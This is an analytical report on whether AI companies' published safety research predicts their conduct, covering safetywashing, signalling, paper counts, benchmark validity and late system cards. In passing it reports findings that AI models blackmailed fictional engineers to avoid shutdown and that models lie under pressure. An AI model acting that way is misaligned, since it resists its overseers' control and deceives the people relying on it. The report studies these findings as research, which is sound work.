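# Whether an AI Lab's Safety Research Predicts Its Safety Conduct

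## What counts as safety research and what counts as safety conduct

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish research on how such models could do harm and how to prevent it. Some publish a great deal, and many people take this as a sign that the company behaves responsibly in other ways, such as lobbying for sensible laws, guarding its models against theft, keeping its promises and listening to employees who object. The inference may be sound, since a company that pays for safety research might well care about safety elsewhere, but the company might also fund research because it costs less than these other measures.

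The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It counts companies' safety papers partly because publishing them can "signal a commitment to safety that goes beyond proprietary interests". It also concludes that public messaging at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differs from what those companies do in business and in legislatures, and it calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since an executive's reassurance is different from a research paper, but together they leave open whether safety research predicts safety conduct.

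Safety research output is the research papers, system cards and safety frameworks that a lab publishes about making AI safe. Safety conduct is what the lab does outside its publications.

### The companies and what they publish

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies. It chose them using a public leaderboard of model quality as of 11 April 2026 and evidence of continued investment, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok) are American or American-owned. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

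"Lab" is a loose word for this group, since some members are parts of larger companies. Google DeepMind is part of Google, Alibaba Cloud is part of Alibaba, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The people who write a company's safety papers and the people who hire its lobbyists may work in different divisions and answer to different managers. A mismatch between the papers and the lobbying is still a fact about the company, but it need not mean that any individual is insincere.

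Research papers are the most familiar kind of output. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up Anthropic's earlier finding that, in fictional ethical dilemmas, models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of this kind to about zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results in separate audits.

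Whether a paper counts as safety research depends on the definition used. The Future of Life Institute includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks from misuse of AI or from models that pursue unintended goals. It excludes research on general capabilities, papers on hallucination (when a model confidently states falsehoods) and system cards. Someone who thinks truthfulness makes a model safer would include the hallucination papers and get different totals.

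The papers' topics matter more for this question. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of which harms safety researchers focus on, classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Three topics made up 72% of them: interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings (761 papers); red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its faults (422); and alignment training, which tries to make a model behave as intended (398). Of all the papers, 93.8% relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people, 0.8% drew on systems in use and 0.4% audited a system.

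Safety papers are nearly always about models rather than organisations. A paper on the internals of a language model contains no information about whether its publisher stores that model securely or opposes a safety bill. If a lab's research does predict its conduct, the two must have a common cause, such as the priorities of the lab's leaders or the kind of people it hires.

A system card, also called a model card, is the report a lab issues with a model, describing its abilities, the safety tests run and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes the evaluations the company ran before release and its judgement under its own policy. Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall than its earlier Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and reported no new concerning alignment properties. System cards can be very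 long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside reader's review of a later Anthropic card, gives that card's length as more than 200 pages. A company writes its system card about its own product, so the card is closer to an annual report than to a journal article.

The last kind of output is the frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a lab states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers pledged to publish such frameworks. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had done so and the other four companies had not. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines thresholds and tiers of risk, gives responsibility to a named officer and provides for outside review of the company's risk reports.

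A safety framework is both a publication and a set of promises, so publishing it counts as research output, while acting on it when a model nears a threshold counts as conduct. The most demanding promise in this area is the pause commitment, in which a company agrees to stop training or releasing models if the models reach stated danger thresholds without adequate safeguards.

### The conduct to compare it with

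Five kinds of conduct bear on the inference:

- Lobbying, meaning what a company says and spends to shape AI law. This includes testimony, replies to consultations, membership of industry coalitions and money for political groups.
- Security, above all the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever steals them has the model.
- Keeping commitments, whether the company made them to a government, alongside other companies or in its own framework.
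- Reporting incidents: whether the company tells governments, other developers and the public when its systems cause serious harm or come close to it.
- Treatment of dissent, meaning what happens to employees who object. Relevant evidence includes dismissals, resignations over safety, and the use of non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid a present or former employee to criticise the company.

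Within these categories, written policy also needs to be separated from practice. The Future of Life Institute scores the text of each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points, and separately looks at the company's record with people who have raised concerns. Only that record counts as conduct, and a lab can do badly on it even if its policy scores well.

Some measures of safety conduct also count safety research, which could mislead. In 2023 AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well the companies had kept them. The scored items include whether a company advances AI safety research and whether it reports the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A lab that publishes more will therefore tend to score higher, so some of any correlation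 between publishing and keeping commitments comes from the scoring itself. A fair test would exclude those two items.

### Three questions inside "predict"

The claim that safety research predicts safety conduct could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

For someone choosing between companies, such as an engineer with two job offers, the question that matters is whether labs that publish more safety research behave better than labs that publish less. Answering it requires comparing companies at one time. With only nine to compare, one or two unusual companies can determine the result.

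Comparing labs cannot show whether one lab's conduct changes when its research output changes, which is what an investor or regulator following a single company needs to know. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one lab publishes forty safety papers a year, another publishes five, and the first keeps more of its promises. If the first lab then drops to twenty papers but keeps its promises as before, output still correctly ranks the two labs, but a change in either lab's output does not predict a change in its conduct. That pattern would arise if something stable, such as the founders' convictions, drove both the research and the conduct.

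A lab can also publish more about safety while promising less. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and that the same four weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. The coincidence is weak evidence, because a document that a company writes to meet a legal deadline shows little about what it would have done voluntarily.

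Outsiders can see some areas of a lab's conduct much better than others. For example, the Future of Life Institute could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. If labs that behave well in one area tend to behave well in others, a lab's visible record on lobbying or promises gives outsiders some grounds for trusting its security, which they can't see. Otherwise, each area needs its own evidence, and conduct in an area without any remains unknown.

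None of the three questions is about whether research *causes* good conduct. If a lab's papers and conduct had a common cause, the papers would be a useful guide to its conduct, but it would not follow that pressing the lab to publish more would improve that conduct.

### Two senses of safetywashing

Critics who reject the inference often call what they see safetywashing. The word comes from greenwashing, which means presenting a company or product as kinder to the environment than it is. Academics were already using an intermediate term, ethics-washing, by 2020. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) applies ethics-washing to cases where ethics "becomes a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

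In its reputational sense, safetywashing means using safety work, or the label of safety, to gain a reputation that conduct does not support. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, July 2022), a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed the word. Scholl's model was an oil company that spends little on a small butterfly preserve and many millions on advertisements about it. As AI alignment attracted money and attention, Scholl expected more people to present themselves or their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. One reader replied that AI ethics researchers already knew the term in 2018, so the post may have recorded the word rather than coined it.

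*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title term in a narrower, technical sense, to mean misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances. It focuses on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers score models, and finds that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general ability. A lab could therefore train a larger model, see its "safety" score rise and announce progress on safety.

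The technical and reputational charges overlap. Scholl's own AI example was a company that described training models to operate other software, which is capability work, as the "safest path to general intelligence". But checking the technical charge requires examining the research and asking whether the score would have risen anyway, while checking the reputational charge requires examining the company. A lab could publish excellent interpretability work and still break its promises, or it could oversell a benchmark and treat its critics well.

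The reputational charge can be true even if the research has value and the researchers are sincere. Scholl guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse towels do a little good on balance, and acknowledged that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. The charge requires evidence that a company gains trust from its safety work and that its conduct falls short of that trust. Showing that conduct falls short is harder than it is for greenwashing, because investigators can measure a factory's emissions, while people who disagree about which AI risks matter will also disagree about what responsible conduct looks like. The charge can therefore easily become an insult for somebody else's priorities.

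### What the evidence can show

Ratings, records of events and insider testimony are the main evidence about conduct. Ratings put every company on one scale, but they depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute, for example, says it cannot independently verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Records such as court rulings, regulators' findings and lobbying filings can establish that a particular event happened, but not how often similar events went unseen. Insiders can describe what was never written down, but few speak, those who do are self-selected, and some are in dispute with the employer they describe.

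Records of events also suffer from visibility bias. Closely watched companies have more recorded failures because more of their failures are seen. The Future of Life Institute found no public or media record of whistleblower or retaliation incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. These companies may treat objectors well, or it may be that nobody objected, that objectors kept quiet, or that no reporter was looking. The Institute notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, which gives employees of DeepSeek and Z.ai a reason to stay silent, but this does not apply to Mistral. Some of the Institute's reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of reported incidents.

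Uneven reporting can distort comparisons between labs because the number of recorded cases is the number that occurred multiplied by the share that became public. If ten cases occur at a heavily reported lab and half become public, the record contains five. If twenty occur at an obscure lab and one in twenty becomes public, the record contains one, so the obscure lab appears to have a fifth as many failures when it had twice as many. A large parent company can add to the distortion because its disputes may be counted against the lab. The Institute's entry for Google DeepMind includes a tribunal claim, dismissed by the judge, that a sales employee elsewhere in Google brought over a manager's sexual misconduct. A small lab with no large parent has no comparable set of disputes.

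The companies that publish the most safety research are also among the most watched, so counting scandals will tend to make them look worse than they are relative to other companies. This could hide a real link between research and good conduct. Ratings can instead make companies that disclose little look worse than they are. When the Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies, it gave zero points wherever it found no information. DeepSeek and Z.ai therefore averaged zero for policy, though the same lack of information gives them a clean record of events.

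## Reasons to expect a link and reasons to expect none

How to interpret ratings and records of events depends partly on whether there was reason to expect a lab's safety research and conduct to go together. There are serious arguments on both sides, though many come from studies of other kinds of organisation.

### Why the two might go together

The simplest argument for a link is that the same people shape a lab's safety research and its conduct. Founders who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe will hire researchers to study the danger. They will probably also want to guard the model weights, keep the company's promises and have laws strict enough to restrain careless rivals.

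Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) offer some support for this in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and suggest that Anthropic's large share of interpretability papers may owe more to the company's values and history than to commercial incentives. But they left values out of their main analysis, partly because companies may become more profit-driven as the financial stakes grow. And a motive that the founders of all three labs shared can explain why one lab behaves better than another only if it has lasted better at some of them than at others.

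A lab's founding priorities are more likely to last where the founders stay in charge. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before offering shares to the public, gives an entity run by its seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. A trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. DeepMind, by contrast, has belonged to Google since 2014. But founders' priorities can change, and founder control would then preserve the new ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write these documents for investors, so the tone is weak evidence of what the founders believe, but it does show that they now have to satisfy investors too.

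Safety researchers might also improve conduct directly. A lab that publishes a lot of safety research employs many people who understand the risks and could object or leave if the company ignored them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies. Some had changed products, for example by finding allies on a product team or by avoiding the word "ethics" and presenting the problem as one of product quality. But success depended on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations disrupted (one intern had three bosses in three months), and many interviewees felt that speaking up was risky for them.

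These interviewees mostly worked on responsible AI at companies with thousands of employees. Safety researchers may have more influence at a lab founded out of concern for safety. Even there, they probably have the most influence over the models they test. An interpretability researcher has no particular reason to know what the company's lobbyists tell a legislator or how well its security team protects the model weights.

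The remaining argument for a link is about signalling. Outsiders can't observe how much a lab cares about safety, and every lab has a reason to say that it cares. A costly signal gets around this problem, because it is an act that reveals something about a company that a less committed company would not pay for. In an October 2023 brief, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, described four kinds of cost that can make a signal credible:

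- Tying hands means making a public commitment that is embarrassing or expensive to abandon. A pause commitment is an example.
- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as when a company agrees to continuing outside verification.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable AI models.

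Interpretability, one of the largest areas of safety research, is in the last group. If labs can recover what they spend on interpretability, even a lab that cares little about safety can afford to fund it.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without taking the action it implies. A good safety paper is hard to fake as a signal of research because somebody has to do the research, but it is easy to fake as a signal of responsible lobbying or tight security because a lab can produce the paper without either. Much of the disagreement about safety research seems to come from treating these signals as the same.

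### Why research might be a poor guide to conduct

Safety research is probably cheap for a large lab. If a lab employed 500 safety researchers at $2 million each per year, including computing (both numbers are invented), it would spend $1 billion a year. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, and at that rate the research would take about 1.5% of annual revenue. Generous use of computing power could make the true share several times larger. The decisions that test a lab's commitment, such as delaying a major model or turning down a large customer, could still cost more.

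Safety research can also serve a company's commercial interests. Delaney and colleagues made an early version of this argument. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted them by topic, and asked what a company would gain from researching each topic. They considered three incentives: a reputation for safety helps attract talented staff and customers, research can prepare a company for regulation, and some safety techniques make the product more useful.

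The largest topic, with 39% of the papers, was improving the use of human feedback in training, which began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots much more helpful. Only three papers addressed whether AI systems seek power, a topic that offers a company little immediate reputational benefit and might limit what its products can do. Interpretability, with 24% of the papers, fits the incentives less well. It impresses technical recruits, but Delaney and colleagues expected most customers not to notice it and its commercial benefits to be indirect. They judged the incentives qualitatively, alongside the paper counts, so the fit between the two is suggestive but not an independent test.

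Incentives can affect the quality of research as well as its topic. A company benefits from showing that its model passed a safety evaluation, so it has a reason to develop evaluations and, as Delaney and colleagues point out, to make them look rigorous while keeping them fairly easy to pass.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that a firm that pays for safety teams, red-teaming and compliance cannot charge a premium for them. If so, a lab that pays for them anyway reveals more about itself than it would if safety were profitable. But the paper also cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially, while only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. Signals that are easy to produce work best on investors who value safety but can't assess it.

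Some safety papers do hurt a lab commercially, especially those that describe a fault in its own product without a fix. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, notes that organisations have strong reasons not to disclose results because they fear for their reputation. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post that draws on conversations with current and former lab staff, reports that a former OpenAI policy researcher found it much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Anthropic's experiments in which AI models blackmailed fictional engineers are therefore better evidence of commitment to safety than a paper on making a chatbot more helpful, though alarming results can also win a lab attention and respect.

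The forum post also gives reasons why a lab committed to safety might publish little. The lab's researchers may be short of time, or may fear that a result would help attackers or help rivals build more capable models. How much a lab publishes is therefore an imperfect measure even of how much safety research it does.

Commercial motives can't explain every gap in the research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that only 4% of corporate AI papers and 6% of academic ones deal with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation. It concludes that business incentives increasingly shape corporate priorities. But academics have no commercial product to protect, so something else, perhaps the difficulty of the work or a lack of data, must account for most of the neglect.

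Even if a lab's research is expensive, sincere and good, its conduct may not match, because of decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice. The classic account is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argue that society expects organisations to have certain departments and programmes, such as research and development units, and that having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. Meeting these expectations often conflicts with working efficiently, so organisations keep departments loosely connected to each other and to the daily work, and take on trust what they might otherwise inspect.

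A lab could easily have a safety team that does excellent work while its policy department opposes a safety bill, its security department puts off an expensive upgrade and its legal department drafts a non-disparagement agreement, with each department meeting its own targets.

Ali and colleagues found much the same division between ethics staff and product teams. Product managers controlled the time and money, and resisted recommendations that would delay a launch. One director, at a company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms, told them he had never needed to consult its fairness team.

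Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* extended the idea of decoupling. As Ali and colleagues explain the argument, a company may carry out its policy faithfully and still achieve little, because the policy is only loosely connected to the outcome. This is more common where outcomes are hard to measure, as they are in AI safety. A lab could run every test in its safety framework without anyone knowing whether those tests would catch a dangerous model.

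Decoupling resembles safetywashing from the outside. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working on generative AI, even defines ethics washing as a failure to turn principles into regular practice. That definition leaves out motive, which matters for predicting what a company will do next. A company that uses safety work to improve its reputation has a reason to keep and hide the gap between its principles and its practice, while a company whose departments have stopped coordinating might close the gap once somebody points it out. Both kinds probably exist. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firmwide coordination, the response could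 be intentional or unplanned.

Safety research might even make conduct worse. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the tendency to feel freer to do something questionable after doing something good. Executives who think of their company as the one that takes safety seriously might find it easier to excuse a broken promise or harsh treatment of a critic. If so, labs that publish more safety research would behave worse than one would otherwise expect.

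Moral licensing is a psychological effect, so at a lab it would have to work through leaders who both take pride in the research and decide how the lab behaves. This is more plausible at a founder-run lab than at a division of a large company, where the people directing the lobbying may have had nothing to do with the papers. Founder control therefore strengthens the case for licensing, as it does the case for a common cause. Researchers have looked for the effect in companies in other industries, but at AI labs it remains a conjecture.

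### How far a paper or a sacrifice should move an estimate

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these arguments combine. In this example, 50 of 100 labs would act well under pressure, such as by keeping a safety promise when breaking it would win them a large contract. An outsider who knows nothing else about a particular lab should put the chance that it would act well at 50%.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 labs would act well. Each of these publishes heavily with probability 0.9, and each of the others does so with probability 0.6, because research brings recruits and customers to any lab. We would then expect 45 of the good labs and 30 of the others to publish heavily. Since 45 of those 75 labs would act well, learning that a lab publishes heavily raises the probability that it would act well only from 50% to 60%.

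Now take an act that costs a lab more money than it brings in. Suppose that good labs perform it with probability 0.4 and other labs with probability 0.1. Then 20 good labs and 5 others perform it, so the act raises the estimated probability that a lab is good to 80%, even though most good labs never perform it. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes may be such an act. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the models.

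What decides how much an outsider learns is the ratio of the two probabilities. In the form of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the lab is good ÷ probability if it is not).

The starting odds are 1 to 1. Heavy publishing has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The costly act has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, which raises the same starting odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The estimate depends on the ratio, not on how common the evidence is among good labs, so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 for heavy publishing would also give 60%. If every lab published heavily, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 50%.

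With the original numbers, a lab's failure to publish heavily is more informative than its publishing heavily. Only 5 good labs and 20 others do not publish heavily, so the estimated chance that such a lab is good falls to 20%. Safety research would then be more useful for ruling labs out than for picking the best. But this result depends on nearly all good labs publishing heavily. If some keep their work private, so that 70% of good labs publish heavily instead of 90%, the estimate rises only to 54% for labs that publish heavily and falls only to 43% for those that don't.

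Applying the ratio once for each paper would also be a mistake, because papers from one lab aren't independent evidence. They may all result from a single decision to fund a team, and once an outsider knows about the team, another paper from it adds little. Treating ten papers as independent, each with a ratio of 1.5, would wrongly raise the estimate from 50% to about 98%.

### What each explanation predicts

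The table lists what to expect from a lab that publishes a lot of safety research, depending on why it publishes. These are tendencies, and a lab may have more than one reason.

| Explanation | Lobbying | Security | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause: leaders' concern about risk drives research and conduct | Supports binding rules, including some that would cost it money | Protects model weights well, even where outsiders can't check | Objectors keep their jobs and sometimes change decisions |
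| Decoupling: departments go their own ways | Lobbies like other technology companies, sometimes against its own researchers' views | Good or bad depending on the security department, with no relation to research output | Treatment varies by manager; safety staff have little say outside their own area |
| Safetywashing: the research is there to gain a reputation | Praises regulation in general and opposes specific bills, preferably through third parties | Strongest where customers or raters look, weak elsewhere | Uses contracts and pressure to keep criticism from becoming public |

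Security should be the best test of which explanation is right, because a lab gains little reputation from precautions that outsiders don't see. That also means outsiders have the least evidence about security.

Many observations cited in arguments about labs fit every row of the table. Long system cards and large numbers of papers do, since the table assumes a lab that publishes heavily. Opposition to one safety bill does too, because leaders who care about risk may sincerely think the bill is badly drafted. Support for a weak bill also fits any of the explanations, because the bill would barely constrain the lab. A careful company can suffer a single theft or leak, and a company with a clean record may have had a breach that nobody detected. When a safety researcher resigns in protest, the lab may have ignored its safety team or deceived the public, but it may also have hired people with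 unusually high standards.

Decoupling and safetywashing are the hardest to tell apart, since both allow good papers alongside poor conduct. Internal documents or testimony about motive could distinguish them, as could evidence from many decisions that a lab behaves well only where outsiders are watching.

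## How much safety work each lab publishes and what its system cards reveal

Testing any of these explanations requires a measure of how much safety work each lab publishes. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index has the widest count, which covers publications on extreme risks from 2023 through May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to May) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
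| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 114 of the 127 items. The order among those three depends on which years are counted. Google DeepMind published the most in 2023 and OpenAI the most in 2024, by a single paper. Without 2025, the totals would be 31 for Google DeepMind, 26 for Anthropic and 19 for OpenAI. The table is much better evidence that three labs publish regularly and six publish little or nothing than of any ranking of the top three.

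### Where the counts come from

Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list for AI Lab Watch, a website assessing what leading labs do about safety, which *Introducing AI Lab Watch* describes as unfunded and unaffiliated. Stein-Perlman drew partly on a spreadsheet by Delaney and colleagues, who included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. Stein-Perlman was stricter about which papers counted as relevant to catastrophic risk.

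That dataset stops in July 2025. The Institute's staff added later publications, as well as entries for xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. The 2025 figures therefore combine two sets of judgements, and some of Anthropic's rise from 11 to 20 could come from the change in who compiled the data.

Stein-Perlman says *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* includes papers somewhat inconsistently and mostly ignores collaborations between labs and outside researchers, and calls both problems "pretty bad". The second could matter a lot, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all mentor outsiders through a training programme called MATS, and the list mostly omits the resulting papers.

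The list also doesn't account for quality, so a minor evaluation counts as much as a discovery that changes how every lab trains its models. Stein-Perlman had already called paper counts "crude" for this reason in *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Stein-Perlman planned to have safety researchers score each paper but gave up, largely because scorers would be hard to find.

The list also doesn't adjust for lab size. Stein-Perlman thought a smaller lab deserved more credit for the same output but found size too hard to measure. Adjusting for it could change the order: 28 papers from a lab of 2,000 people is more per person than 40 papers from a lab of 4,000 (the staff numbers are invented).

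Stein-Perlman also argues that most of the credit for a lab's papers belongs to the researchers, and that the papers' value mostly shows whether good researchers want to work there. Their willingness to work there could still be evidence of the lab's conduct, since some safety researchers would avoid a lab they thought irresponsible. But researchers also choose labs for the strongest models, computing power and pay, regardless of the company's lobbying.

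Definitions affect the counts even more than these adjustments do. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) reports more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety, while the Institute's list has 24 for Google DeepMind in 2023 and 2024. Both numbers may be accurate, because Google's figure covers a wider range of topics and probably more of the company.

A company with a zero in the table may still do safety work. Z.ai has no counted papers, but it told the Institute that it logs all internal use of its models for at least 30 days and monitors suspicious outputs live. The Institute had to take this on trust. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so xAI's zero is probably a more accurate measure of its safety work.

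### Counting titles instead

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures the share of each lab's publications that concern safety. Its author collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. The author used a Google language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the topic was safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each lab's share over time.

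The safety share of Anthropic's publications fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Anthropic's decline seems to conflict with the Institute's count, in which its annual safety output nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. They could both be right, because Anthropic's safety share would fall if its publications about products grew faster than those about safety.

The title count has serious weaknesses. It missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment site. The author also concedes that a post on a company's front page differs from an entry in an index of papers, so comparing levels between companies makes little sense.

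A deeper problem is that labs publish little of the research that improves their best models. Suppose a lab publishes 20 safety papers and 20 capability papers a year, then decides to keep the capability work secret. Its safety share doubles from 50% to 100% although its research hasn't changed. DeepMind publishes a lot of work on scientific applications, which lowers its share. The Institute's list is the better of the two measures for comparing labs.

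### When a safety score mostly measures ability

Counting papers assumes that what labs present as safety progress really is safety progress. The technical charge of safetywashing is that capability gains are sometimes presented as safety gains. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how far safety benchmarks allow this.

The researchers began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the test scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. A value of 1 means the two rankings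 are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

For comparison, the tests of ability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and Ren, Basart and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. The table gives some of their results, with all benchmarks scored so that higher means safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
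| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked ability closely. On those with negative values, more capable models did worse.

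The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p),

where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower is better. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09 = 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model appears far better. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, against 0.20 for a measure that uses only the first part.

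A high correlation makes an improvement poor evidence of effort on safety. The improvement can still be worthwhile, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users.

The models in that study are now old, but later work mostly supports its warning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to test the same safety concept often ranked the models differently, and several kinds of safety benchmark correlated more strongly with tests of ability than with each other. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024.

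The BBQ benchmark tests for bias with questions such as which of two people at a gym is strong, when the passage gives no way to know. A biased model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is also often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Ren, Basart and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for reporting a version of BBQ as a safety metric, so developers seem not to have changed their reporting much.

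Honesty should also be measured separately from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models lie under pressure and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

For AI agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions, the results depend heavily on the test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks. On one, a program that labelled every record of an agent's behaviour "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found early signs on several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

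Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Across seven models, two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Correlations across nine AI companies could be misleading for the same reason.

### Late and missing system cards

System cards are a second measure of how much safety work a lab publishes, and outsiders can check whether and when a lab released one. Three cases from 2025 are well known.

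Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke the promises Google had made in Seoul. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

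OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of independent assessment of AI companies. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. That is reasonable if the company has already tested a stronger model, but it lets the company decide which models count as frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one the following month.

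Google DeepMind and OpenAI rank second and third in number of safety papers, and xAI has none, yet all three had a lapse within about four months. Publishing many papers did not guarantee a timely system card, even though both are safety research output. However, three cases are too few to compare rates, and a company that releases many models has more chances to miss a card.

Whether Google was late with its safety post for a more recent model depends on what counts as release. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon". Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported the same day that selected users were getting access but the public was not. Google published the safety post on 13 October, which was 13 days late if access for selected users counts as release, and possibly not late at all if it doesn't.

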